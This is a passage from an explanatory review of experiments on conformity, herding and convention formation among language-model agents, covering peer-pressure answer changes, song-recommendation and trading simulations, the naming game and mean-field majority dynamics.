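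Peers that claimed expertise or set out a formal argument also reduced the larger model's accuracy on exam questions. These styles did not lower the smaller model's accuracy any further, and it sometimes scored slightly higher against them.

### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

An agent that gives way may be correcting a mistake or abandoning a right answer. Qu and colleagues measured both on 2,500 multiple-choice questions, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered alone and then saw the answers of six peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six peers gave the same answer, either right or wrong.

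Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When all the peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 15.6 per cent at baseline to 62.9 per cent. When they all agreed on the right answer, the share of wrong answers that became correct rose from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent.

The size of this difference depends heavily on the baseline, where the right answer already had three votes to one for each alternative. Many wrong answers had therefore been corrected before the peers became unanimous. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, abandoned 95.5 per cent of its correct answers when all the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers when they were all right. It followed the group in both cases, yet by the study's measure it was far easier to mislead than to correct, because 55.6 per cent of its wrong answers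 had already become correct in the baseline. Averaged over the four models, the final rates of 62.9 and 51.5 per cent are much closer than the two increases. The questions that a model first got wrong were probably also harder.

Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite. On MMLU, their models adopted their peers' unanimous correct answer in 59.6 per cent of the cases where they had been wrong, more than twice the rate at which they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The gap was in the same direction but smaller on GPQA and SimpleQA. Their models were larger than Qu and colleagues' models, and the prompt with the peers' answers left out the model's own earlier answer, which Qu and colleagues kept in the conversation. It is unclear which of these differences matters. Together, the two studies don't support a general rule that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

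Models also change some answers for reasons other than peer influence. When all six peers in Qu and colleagues' experiment said only that they were unsure, the models still changed 25.3 per cent of their answers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) argues that most of the conformity in tests of peer pressure doesn't depend on anyone having spoken. This would fit the idea that a model sometimes just continues a pattern in the text. But continuing a pattern can't be the whole explanation, because changing only the description of the peers changes how often models follow them.

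### Telling agents to resist

An obvious remedy is to tell agents to think for themselves. Whether this helps depends on who is right:

| Agent alone | Peers | Best response | What models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keep the answer | No conflict to test |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the answer | Kept it in 74.9% of cases (Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU) |
| Wrong | Right | Take the peers' answer | Took it in 59.6% of cases (Hussain and Nielbo, MMLU) |
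| Wrong | Wrong | Look for another answer | Moved to the peers' wrong answer in 56.8% of cases (Qu and colleagues) |

Hussain and Nielbo call the rate in the second row resistance and the rate in the third row receptivity. A remedy that makes an agent ignore all its peers would score perfectly on resistance, so it would look successful in a test where the peers are always wrong.

Hussain and Nielbo tried five remedies that required the model to answer immediately. The most effective, which asked the model to reconsider the question on its own merits, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Telling the model that it was a confident, independent expert raised resistance by 4.5 points and lowered receptivity by 9.5. Another instruction, designed to avoid this trade-off, told the model to change its answer only if it could identify a specific reason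 why the peers were right. It raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the five remedies and the untreated models lie close to a single downward-sloping line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. A straight line accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the variation on each of the three question sets.

A simple model of the decision explains why. Suppose an agent has confidence *s* in its own answer and gives the peers' agreement a weight *w*. It keeps its answer if *s* is greater than *w* and switches otherwise. Telling it to be independent lowers *w*, so it keeps some correct answers that it would have given up, but also some wrong ones that it would have corrected, because the instruction doesn't help it tell them apart. To keep more correct answers and also correct more wrong ones, the agent needs further evidence about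 the question that raises *s* when its answer is right and lowers *s* when it is wrong.

Working through the problem can provide such evidence. Hussain and Nielbo's sixth remedy was to have the models reason step by step before answering. In the 20 MMLU subjects where the answer can usually be worked out, such as mathematics and physics, this raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that mostly test recall, it had no clear effect on either. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other remedies did. GPQA questions can be worked out in principle, but these models rarely managed it.

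Reasoning didn't remove the trade-off in the smaller models that Qu and colleagues tested either. When their peers were unanimously wrong, the models abandoned 36.5 per cent of their correct answers with reasoning, down from 63.9 per cent without it, but they also corrected fewer of their own mistakes. Their initial reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a wrong argument could make them keep a wrong answer. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up the answer or running a calculation would work better than reasoning alone, but they didn't test this.

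Without such a check, the best setting depends on how often each case arises. On MMLU, asking a model to reconsider the question raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3, so it helps overall only if the agent is right and its peers wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse. On SimpleQA, the instruction raised resistance by 10.0 points and lowered receptivity by 8.0, so it would help even if the two cases were equally common. A designer who expects someone to plant false answers would want more resistance than one whose agents consult more accurate peers.

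All of these remedies work through the prompt. Training might do better if it taught an agent to recognise good evidence, but it could instead make the agent stubborn. Hussain and Nielbo point out that earlier researchers trained models to yield less to human users' opinions without measuring how much harm this did when the user was right.

Cho and colleagues argue that the right degree of conformity improves joint work. They had five copies of GPT-4o mini each answer 500 difficult MMLU-Pro questions, then revise their answers after seeing those of the other four. A group got a question right only if all five final answers were correct. Groups scored 18 per cent when the format and order of the peers' answers were random. To encourage copying, the researchers described the peers as having graduate degrees, included their reasons and showed disagreeing answers first. Agents then changed 63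 per cent of their answers, and groups scored 29 per cent. In the condition meant to discourage copying, agents changed 36 per cent of their answers and groups scored 16 per cent. Telling the agents to be agreeable or stubborn made almost no difference to the score.

This is weak support for more conformity, because only the high-scoring condition always gave the agents one another's reasons. Those agents may have done better because the reasons contained useful information, and the experiment can't separate that effect from a greater readiness to copy. Agreement was more common in the condition meant to discourage copying, where 69 per cent of groups were unanimous, but fewer than a quarter of those groups were right. In the high-scoring condition, 54 per cent were unanimous, and just over half of those were right. Cho and colleagues also had five agents reason step by step without seeing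 one another's answers. These agents agreed on only 28 per cent of the questions, but were right about four-fifths of the time when they did.

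## Do groups of language-model agents follow the crowd more than people do?

Experiments have had opposite results. Agents that recommend songs follow popularity counts more than people do, and songs that take an early lead tend to keep it. Agents that trade a simulated asset copy one another less than professional traders do, and often ignore other traders. The difference probably comes from how the agents see others' choices and whether they can calculate an answer from their own evidence.

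### Songs with a popularity count

Hashemi and colleagues ran their song experiment with 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each model had 17 separate worlds. One was the independent world of 1,440 agents. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who took turns and saw the current recommendation counts for the 48 songs. In the eight worlds with weak influence, the counts appeared next to the titles and the program shuffled the list for every agent. In the eight with strong influence, the most recommended song came first and this was stated in the prompt.

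The songs came from a music generator, so no model could have read about them in training. The agents read lyrics of 131 to 172 words and heard no music. They saw the counts when they picked four titles to read and again when they decided which of the four to recommend. Popularity could therefore raise a song's chance of being read and then its chance of being recommended.

Five of the models reasoned before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight, including GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three sizes of Gemma 3, answered immediately.

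The researchers' first measure is divergence, which is how far the songs' shares of the recommendations have moved from the independent baseline. If song *i* has a share *p*ᵢ in a world with counts and *b*ᵢ in the independent world, the divergence is

*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ)

which is zero when all the shares are the same. Suppose one song gets 5 per cent of the recommendations in the independent world and 30 per cent in a world with counts, while the other songs keep their proportions to one another. Then *D* is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.95), or 0.32. If the song's share rises to 61 per cent instead, *D* is 1.18.

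Divergence can be high because every world exaggerates the same favourite or because each world has a different one. The second measure, unpredictability, distinguishes these cases. It is the difference in a song's share between two worlds with the same kind of influence, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. This average is small because most songs have small shares. Multiplying it by 24 gives a figure that is easier to interpret, the proportion of recommendations that would have to go to other songs for two typical worlds to match.

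### How the agents compared with people

Agents herded in all 13 populations. Average divergence across the models was about nine times as high as in the Music Lab data under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The average under strong influence was 1.19, roughly the value in the example of a song that goes from 5 to 61 per cent.

For the eight models that answered immediately, outcomes were also more than twice as unpredictable as they were for people, under both kinds of influence. Unpredictability under strong influence averaged 0.0292, so about 70 per cent of the recommendations would have to move for two worlds to match, compared with 7 per cent for random halves of the independent world.

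The reasoning models herded much less than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. With a ranked list, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human level, while that of Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, was more than eight times the human level. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people in that condition.

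Divergence was also lower in models that scored higher on an index of general ability, with a rank correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The more capable models are mostly reasoning models and also differ in size and training, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these matters. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but warn that harder tasks, conversation and pressure to conform could increase it.

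By one measure, the Gini coefficient, the reasoning models were less affected than people. The coefficient is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single song has everything. The counts raised it by 0.15 under weak influence and 0.31 under strong influence for people, and by 0.13 and 0.19 for the reasoning models. However, the models had strong shared favourites before they saw any counts, so their coefficient started at 0.53, against 0.19 for people, and had less room to rise.

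The measured gap between people and agents under strong influence may also be smaller than the real one. People tend to choose from the top of a list even when its order is random, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all positions. When the list puts popular songs first, people's tendency to choose from the top makes them look more responsive to popularity than they are. This can't affect the results under weak influence, where a song's position was unrelated to its count.

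### Early leaders and self-correction

To see how much the first choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared the songs' shares among the first 30 agents in each world with their shares among all later agents. They also compared each song's share in the worlds with counts to its share in the independent world. The correlations were:

| Population | Influence | With independent shares | Between first 30 and later |
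|---|---|---|---|
| People | Weak | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| People | Strong | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | Weak | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning models | Strong | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | Weak | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Other models | Strong | 0.34 | 0.93 |

Agents that share the same tastes will make similar choices early and late, so a high number in the last column doesn't prove copying. Comparing the two columns is more informative. In Gemma 3 4B's worlds with a ranked list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the songs' appeal to agents that saw no counts hardly predicted them (0.12). The later agents in those worlds mostly reproduced whatever ranking the first 30 had produced.

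Human choices drifted back towards independent taste in 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with counts, as van de Rijt had found. Agents' choices moved closer to the independent ranking from the first half to the second in some worlds and further from it in others. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero.

The more capable models didn't reliably correct themselves either, though this matters less when a population stays near its independent ranking throughout. Correction might also take more than 720 agents. Many of these agents may have given the counts too much weight to reduce an undeserved lead, or had preferences too weak to outweigh the counts.

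### What limits the song comparison

Nobody gave the same lyrics and instructions to people. The Music Lab visitors heard real songs, chose how many to listen to, and downloaded the ones they wanted to keep. The agents read exactly four sets of lyrics and decided whether to recommend them to others. This last difference could matter a great deal, because someone recommending songs to others has more reason to look at what has been popular than someone choosing songs for personal use. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark.

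Titles such as "Plastic Moons" also gave the agents little information about the songs, so the counts were often the most informative details they had when choosing what to read. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for all 13 models. Herding thus seems to get worse when agents can examine only a few options. Making the models' word choices less random did not reduce herding.

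Each population consisted of copies of a single model. The copies did not talk to one another and received no reward for choosing well or for conforming. Groups that mix several models could behave differently, especially if the models have different preferences.

### Earlier evidence on adoption thresholds

Much older models had already shown results similar to those for songs. Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, estimated adoption thresholds for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These are Granovetter's thresholds, expressed here as the share of friends who must adopt something before a person or agent does.

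The researchers used two surveys that people had already answered. In the first, 284 people repeatedly chose one of three imaginary messaging apps, or none. The apps differed in features such as video calls, and in the percentage of the person's friends who already used them. In the second, 277 people chose among policies for capturing and storing carbon. The policies differed in features such as cost, starting date and the percentage of friends in favour. The models answered the same questions, and each agent's prompt gave the age, education, income and other details of one human participant.

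The choices show how much weight each participant gives to friends, and the threshold follows from that weight. Suppose that, based on an app's features alone, someone values switching to it 2 points less than not switching, and every 10 per cent of friends who use it adds half a point. That person will switch once 40 per cent of friends have done so. If every 10 per cent adds a full point, the threshold is 20 per cent.

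In the policy survey, the percentage of friends in favour accounted for 13 per cent of the total importance in people's choices, ranking sixth out of seven attributes. It accounted for 32 per cent in Gemini's choices and 51 per cent in GPT-3.5's. In the app survey, it was the most important attribute for both people and models. The models generally had lower thresholds than people in both surveys.

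Hitz and colleagues then used the estimated thresholds to simulate how the apps and policies would spread through 18 real social networks. When GPT-3.5 agents held a fifth of the positions and a random 1 per cent of members adopted first, policies gained 1.14 times as much support, and apps 2.22 times as many users, as in an all-human network. No agent in these simulations reacted to an actual neighbour, since the program applied thresholds estimated from answers about imaginary friends. The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the survey resembles the song experiment in that the agents chose according to taste and the prompt displayed popularity as a number next to each option.

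### Traders that ignore the crowd

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) found much less copying in a simulated financial market. Hansen and Lee, both at the US Federal Reserve, repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009, in which the traders were 32 finance professionals in London.

Each market has eight traders and one asset, which is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. A white signal points to 100 and a blue signal to 0, and each trader's signal is right 70 per cent of the time. In every round, the traders state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing at the current price for each possible signal. The computer then picks one trader, draws that trader's signal and carries out the matching decision. Everyone sees the trade but not the signal. A program called the market maker then adjusts the price before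 the next round.

In one version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price already reflects all the evidence in earlier trades. A trader therefore never has a reason to follow the majority, and can do no better than to buy with a white signal and sell with a blue one.

In another version, the market maker believes there is only a 15 per cent chance that anyone has news about the asset, so it assumes that most trades are random and moves the price too little. Traders with a signal know that there is news and that almost all earlier trades came from people with their own signals. After several purchases, they should buy even with a blue signal, because the price is still too low.

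The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Their decisions, averaged over the four models, compare with those of the professionals as follows (in per cent):

| Decision | People, accurate price | Agents, accurate price | People, slow price | Agents, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow own signal | 46 | 61 | 51 | 97 |
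| Same trade with either signal | 19 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – with the majority | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| – against the majority | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| No trade with either signal | 12 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

In most of the remaining decisions, the trader followed one signal and did not trade on the other. Hansen and Lee count the second row as cascades, which gives a range of 0 to 9 per cent for agents. Their July 2025 draft, which covered only three models, gave 0 to 5 per cent. They put the human figure at around 20 per cent, but the table has 19 per cent in one version and 12 in the other. They estimate by simulation that only some of those human decisions went with the majority, so the difference in actual herding is about 5 or 6 percentage points.

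The agents never followed the majority, even when earlier trades justified it. In one market, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had done nothing, and the slow market maker had raised the price only to 62. An agent that took account of these trades would value the asset at 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one, so it would buy either way. An agent running on Claude 3.7 valued it at 70 and 30, so it would have sold with a blue signal. Those values are correct for the first trader in a market, who has no earlier trades to learn from.

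The same mistake explains why some agents traded against the majority. If an agent always values the asset at 70 or 30, it will sell with either signal once the price is above 70 and buy with either signal once the price is below 30. One agent was willing to buy at 15.52, after four of the previous six rounds had ended in a sale, because it reasoned that the asset was worth 30 even with a blue signal.

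With the slow price, following one's own signal was often a mistake, although Hansen and Lee call it rational. Herding was the most profitable choice in 37 per cent of the agents' decisions, but they never did it. The professionals herded profitably in only 4 per cent of decisions, when it would have been profitable in 40 per cent. The agents' bias is a more extreme form of one found in other human experiments. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes a 2010 analysis by the economist Weizsäcker, which pooled experiments on sequential choice and found that people follow their own evidence more often than they should. *Learning Through Imitation* also cites later work suggesting that the error is smaller than that analysis implied.

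In a third version, the price stayed at 50. This setup resembles the queue of agents deciding whether to adopt a crop, where a lead of two adoptions is enough to start a cascade. The agents still followed their own signals in more than 99 per cent of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 38 per cent.

### When the prompt recommends herding

Telling the agents to maximise profit did not make them herd. Hansen and Lee gave some agents the persona of a professional trader who maximises profit for a firm, and others the persona of a robo-adviser that uses all available information to maximise its payoff. Both groups traded much like agents without a persona. It also made little difference whether a unit of the game's currency was worth nothing or a million pounds.

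Agents did herd when advised that it was the best choice. In this variation, a program calculated the most profitable decision in each round. When that decision was to buy or sell regardless of the signal, the prompt included the advice that it was "optimal to follow the herd". With the slow price, the agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions, though the advice appeared in 82 per cent. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75 per cent of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 40 per cent. Nova Pro never herded and usually made no trade when its signal conflicted with the advice. Average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units.

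Hansen and Lee use this variation as a stand-in for the tuning a financial firm would do before letting agents trade. The comparison is generous, because the prompt gave the models the answer, which a real firm wouldn't know. The results show that most of these models herd when told to, but not whether they can be taught to recognise when herding is profitable.

Profitable herding can also harm the market. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 rounds of trading by agents that behaved like the advised ones. In a typical run, the price reached the asset's true value faster than with the original agents. But in a few runs it settled near the wrong value, because the signals that started the herd happened to be wrong.

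The agents' independence also depended on details that should not matter. When the researchers used red for good news and green for bad news, about a quarter of all decisions were backwards. Claude 3.5 made nearly all of these errors. Llama 3, which had rarely made the same trade with both signals, now sometimes followed the majority. It still treated green as a good sign despite the instructions. Claude 3.7, the newest of the four models, traded much as before.

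In *Too Smart to be Human*, Garcia (2026) also found that simulated investors were reluctant to follow a crowd. People tend to buy a stock that suddenly gets a lot of attention, but agents bought 45 per cent less of it in a simulated year of trading. Garcia suggests that training text contains more advice on how to invest well than descriptions of how people invest. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of popularity, though, because trading costs rose at the same time as attention. Agents with a persona meant to chase popular stocks mentioned the cost in 61 per cent of their explanations for not trading.

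### Why the results differ

The age of the models doesn't explain the contrast. In the song experiment, the weaker models herded most, and the trading agents all ran on models several generations old. If age were the main factor, the traders should have copied one another a lot. Incentives probably don't explain it either. The song agents had nothing to gain from a good choice and the traders did, but the traders behaved much the same when their profits were worthless.

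A more promising explanation is that the traders knew how accurate their own signals were. The prompt gave the accuracy as 70 per cent, so an agent could calculate a value for the asset and compare it with the price. There is no correct answer when judging a song, and the prompt includes no number for how far an agent should trust its own taste.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* provides a partial test. Nine models each received one piece of evidence of their own and the decisions of one to three advisers, with a stated accuracy that was the same for all of them. The analysis estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the correct weight:

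| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on own evidence | Weight on each adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

When all the evidence was poor, agents gave a single adviser's decision almost twice as much weight as their own evidence. In the medical task, they still gave the adviser slightly more weight. They gave their own evidence more weight only in the investment task, where the evidence was best. This would explain heavy copying in matters of taste, where an agent has no firm evidence of its own. But each level of accuracy was tested on a different subject, so some of the difference could be due to how models treat legal and financial questions.

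Stated accuracy can't be the whole explanation either. In the investment task, the models gave each adviser a weight of 0.71, so two advisers could outweigh the agent's own evidence. Hansen and Lee's traders also had signals that were right 70 per cent of the time, yet they gave earlier trades almost no weight. One difference is that the investment prompt stated how accurate the advisers were, while the traders had to work out that another trader's purchase probably meant a white signal.

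Other evidence also suggests that agents use opinions that are stated outright and miss those they have to infer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites an experiment in which models copied financial analysts' ratings when the prompt included them, so a financial setting alone doesn't make models independent. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested models on a human experiment in which four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a waiting time. A long wait is a drawback, but it can also mean that better-informed customers have chosen to buy. None of the models reproduced all the human results. Some of the simulated customers may have missed this signal, or the informed ones may not have behaved in a way that produced it.

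The song counts needed no such inference because they appeared next to every title, and a higher number was an obvious reason to look at a song. Popularity came up in every log of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The song agents also had to narrow 48 titles down to four, which is quick to do by count, while a trader has only one asset to consider.

In most markets, the price also discourages copying, since each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Song recommendations have no price that rises as they accumulate. This difference could matter outside the laboratory, but it doesn't explain Hansen and Lee's results, because their agents didn't herd even when the price stayed fixed.

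A direct test would give the same agents both kinds of signal in the same task. For example, the trading prompt could show a running count of buyers and sellers next to the price, or state how reliable earlier trades are. If the traders then began to follow the majority, the form of the signal would be the cause. If they still ignored it, the more likely explanation would be the difference between tasks that involve taste and tasks that involve calculation.

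The human groups differ too. The Music Lab participants were website visitors choosing music, while the traders were professionals playing a game for real money. A model could therefore be more prone to herding than one group and less prone than the other without changing its own behaviour.

Newer models don't make such comparisons much easier. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, simulate 30 classic social science experiments. In each one, they changed a single condition and checked whether the simulated group changed in the same direction as the human group. Each model's score was the share of results that went the right way minus the share that went the wrong way. The best model scored 0.45. On the seven experiments about networks, communication and collective intelligence, the eight models averaged 0.01, so they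 went the wrong way about as often as the right way.

The models did better on those seven experiments when Zheng and colleagues asked them to predict the human result instead of simulating it, with an average score of 0.60. Paraphrasing the instruction that assigned agents their roles also moved the best model's overall score from 0.45 to as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.59. Hashemi and colleagues used only one wording in each condition, so the prompt's wording could explain some of the ninefold gap between agents and people.

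## How does a group settle on one option when none is better?

When several options are equally good, a group can still benefit from agreeing on one, as when programmers on a project all use the same name for a variable. A convention is a choice that members of a group keep making because the others do, though another would have worked as well. An agent that copies its peers in such a case loses nothing, because no other option is better. It is less obvious how a group reaches a convention with nobody in charge, and why it reaches that one rather than another.

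### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. An encounter has five steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules, ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five encounters. The record shows what the agent chose, what its partner chose and how many points it scored.
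3. Both agents choose a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. The encounter enters both agents' memories and replaces the oldest one if the memory is full.

Each agent reads a prompt that describes a two-player game, then answers which letter "Player 1" should pick. The prompt doesn't mention a population, and agents score points only for matching their current partner.

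Two agents that choose at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early encounters fail. Several letters stay about equally common for a while, and then one takes over. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all settled on one letter by round 15, and only the older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 populations also reached agreement with 200 agents or 26 letters.

One letter takes over because of how the agents react to success and failure. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched in their first encounter kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, while those that had failed switched to their partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. A slightly more common letter therefore produces more matches and more agents switch to it, which makes it more common still.

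### A group preference that a first choice doesn't reveal

If the letters are interchangeable, each should win equally often. They didn't. When agents could use the whole alphabet, Llama 3 populations always settled on A, simply because nearly every agent picked A in its first encounter. The game with the two letters Q and M gave a stranger result. Agents with an empty memory chose each letter about half the time, but the populations mostly settled on M. Ashery and colleagues give the following counts, with the last two columns showing the committed agents needed to overturn each convention, as a share of the population:

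| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 agents first show a preference for M in their third encounter. Suppose an agent chose M when its first partner chose Q, then switched to Q when its second partner chose M. After these two failures, it chooses M, its latest partner's choice, 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, so that the latest partner chose Q, the agent chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, agents choose M 56 per cent of the time, and this advantage grows as more pairs match on M.

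Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents look neutral in isolation. But it is a property of the single model, and a tester can find it by giving one agent various histories. The tester also needs to know which histories occur in practice. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 agents lean slightly towards Q on average, so a test that stopped there would predict the wrong winner.

Training models to follow instructions doesn't seem to be what makes populations favour particular options. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training chose two random strings of characters almost equally often at first, but chose one of them 63 per cent of the time after a single encounter. Populations of the ordinary Llama 3 also kept favouring particular options when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced the letters with random strings.

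### How many dissenters overturn a convention?

To test how firmly a convention holds, the researchers filled every agent's memory with one letter and then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. An ordinary agent remembers only its last five encounters. If a fifth of its partners are committed, the chance that it remembers at least one failure with a committed partner is about two in three. Each failure makes the agent more likely to switch, and if enough agents switch, they start matching one another on the new letter.

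The population stayed in a mixed state until the number of committed agents passed a critical level, above which everyone switched. According to Ashery and colleagues, theoretical models put the critical share for such changes between 10 and 40 per cent, and an experiment with people supports 25 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations needed a similar share, 21 per cent, to switch from either letter. In the other populations, the favoured letter M was harder to replace than Q. One committed agent among 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 needed a committed majority of 67 per cent to give up M.

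These thresholds are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3, and most are based only on changes completed within 30 rounds. A smaller committed group might have succeeded with more time.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

Running a large population this way takes a lot of computation because every choice requires a call to the model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this by relying on the fact that an agent's choice depends only on its memory. With two words and five remembered encounters, there are 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, and simulated agents then looked up these probabilities. An earlier version of the paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025),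 compared such probabilities with the model's actual choices for 64 shorter memories. Four differed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. The method allowed populations of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London.

The study used four models and eleven pairs of words with social meanings, such as "man" and "woman". In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse one. Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" in their first choice, and their populations settled on "Mexican" far more reliably than that lean would suggest. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African". Llama 3.1 agents that initially preferred "straight" to "gay" formed populations that settled on "gay". The standard theoretical naming game, in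 which each agent has a fixed preference, can produce only the first of these effects.

Which option a group settles on also depends on the model. Individual agents of all four models had almost no preference between "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4 settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

Group size affected how likely a population was to settle on a particular word. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", 60 per cent of populations settled on "African" with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and practically 100 per cent with 1,000. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

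In a small group, a few lucky matches can put one word into most agents' memories before other factors have much effect. The first matches depend on the agents' initial preferences and on chance. In a large group, the lucky matches for one word roughly cancel those for the other, as heads and tails do in a long series of coin tosses, so the outcome depends on how agents typically react to their experiences. Group size had the same effect when agents also exchanged short reasons for their choices, though this test was limited because it required many more calls to the model.

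### Mean-field theory

When chance averages out, mean-field theory can be used to calculate a group's course without simulating each member. It feeds the group's average behaviour back into the response function, the probability that one agent picks an option given how many others have picked it. Granovetter's calculation for the crowd in the square worked this way. The method is most accurate in a large group where everyone can meet or see everyone else, because all members then face the same conditions. Applying it to groups linked by uneven networks takes more care.

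*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested the simplest case with language models, using ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each group of agents started evenly split between two opinions, labelled k and z. The program repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory, received no reward, and did not see their own previous answer. The program swapped the two labels at random so that a preference for one letter could not favour either side.

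Let *m* be the majority's lead, which is the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. An even split gives *m* = 0, a split of 60 to 40 gives 0.2, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

*P*(*m*) = (1 + tanh(*bm*)) / 2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. The number *b*, which the study calls the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At *b* = 0 they toss a coin, and at a very high *b* they always join the larger side.

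Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports option k. With *b* = 0.8, the next agent has a 58 per cent chance of picking k. This is less than k's current share, so the lead tends to shrink. With *b* = 1.5, the chance is 65 per cent and the lead tends to grow. The same rule applied to the popularity counts that van de Rijt studied.

The average answer, counting k as 1 and z as −1, is *P*(*m*) − (1 − *P*(*m*)), which equals tanh(*bm*). If everyone in a large group answered at once, the new lead would therefore be

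*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh(*b* *m*(*t*))

Starting from 0.2 with *b* = 0.8, the lead falls to 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, and eventually to zero. With *b* = 1.5, it rises to 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.68 and levels off at 0.86, a split of 93 to 7, because tanh(1.5 × 0.86) is again 0.86. If z had led at the start, the group would have ended at −0.86. Agents in the experiment answered one at a time, so their group moves more gradually but settles at the same values.

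The outcome depends on whether *b* is above or below 1. For a small lead, tanh(*bm*) is almost equal to *bm*, so each round multiplies the lead by about *b*. If *b* is below 1, any lead dies out and the group stays divided, but if *b* is above 1, an even split is unstable because the slightest imbalance grows. Physicists have long used the same equation for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with the majority.

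Full agreement requires *b* to be greater than 1. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the opposite option with probability about *e*^(−2*b*), so a group of *N* agents has about *N* *e*^(−2*b*) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when *b* exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

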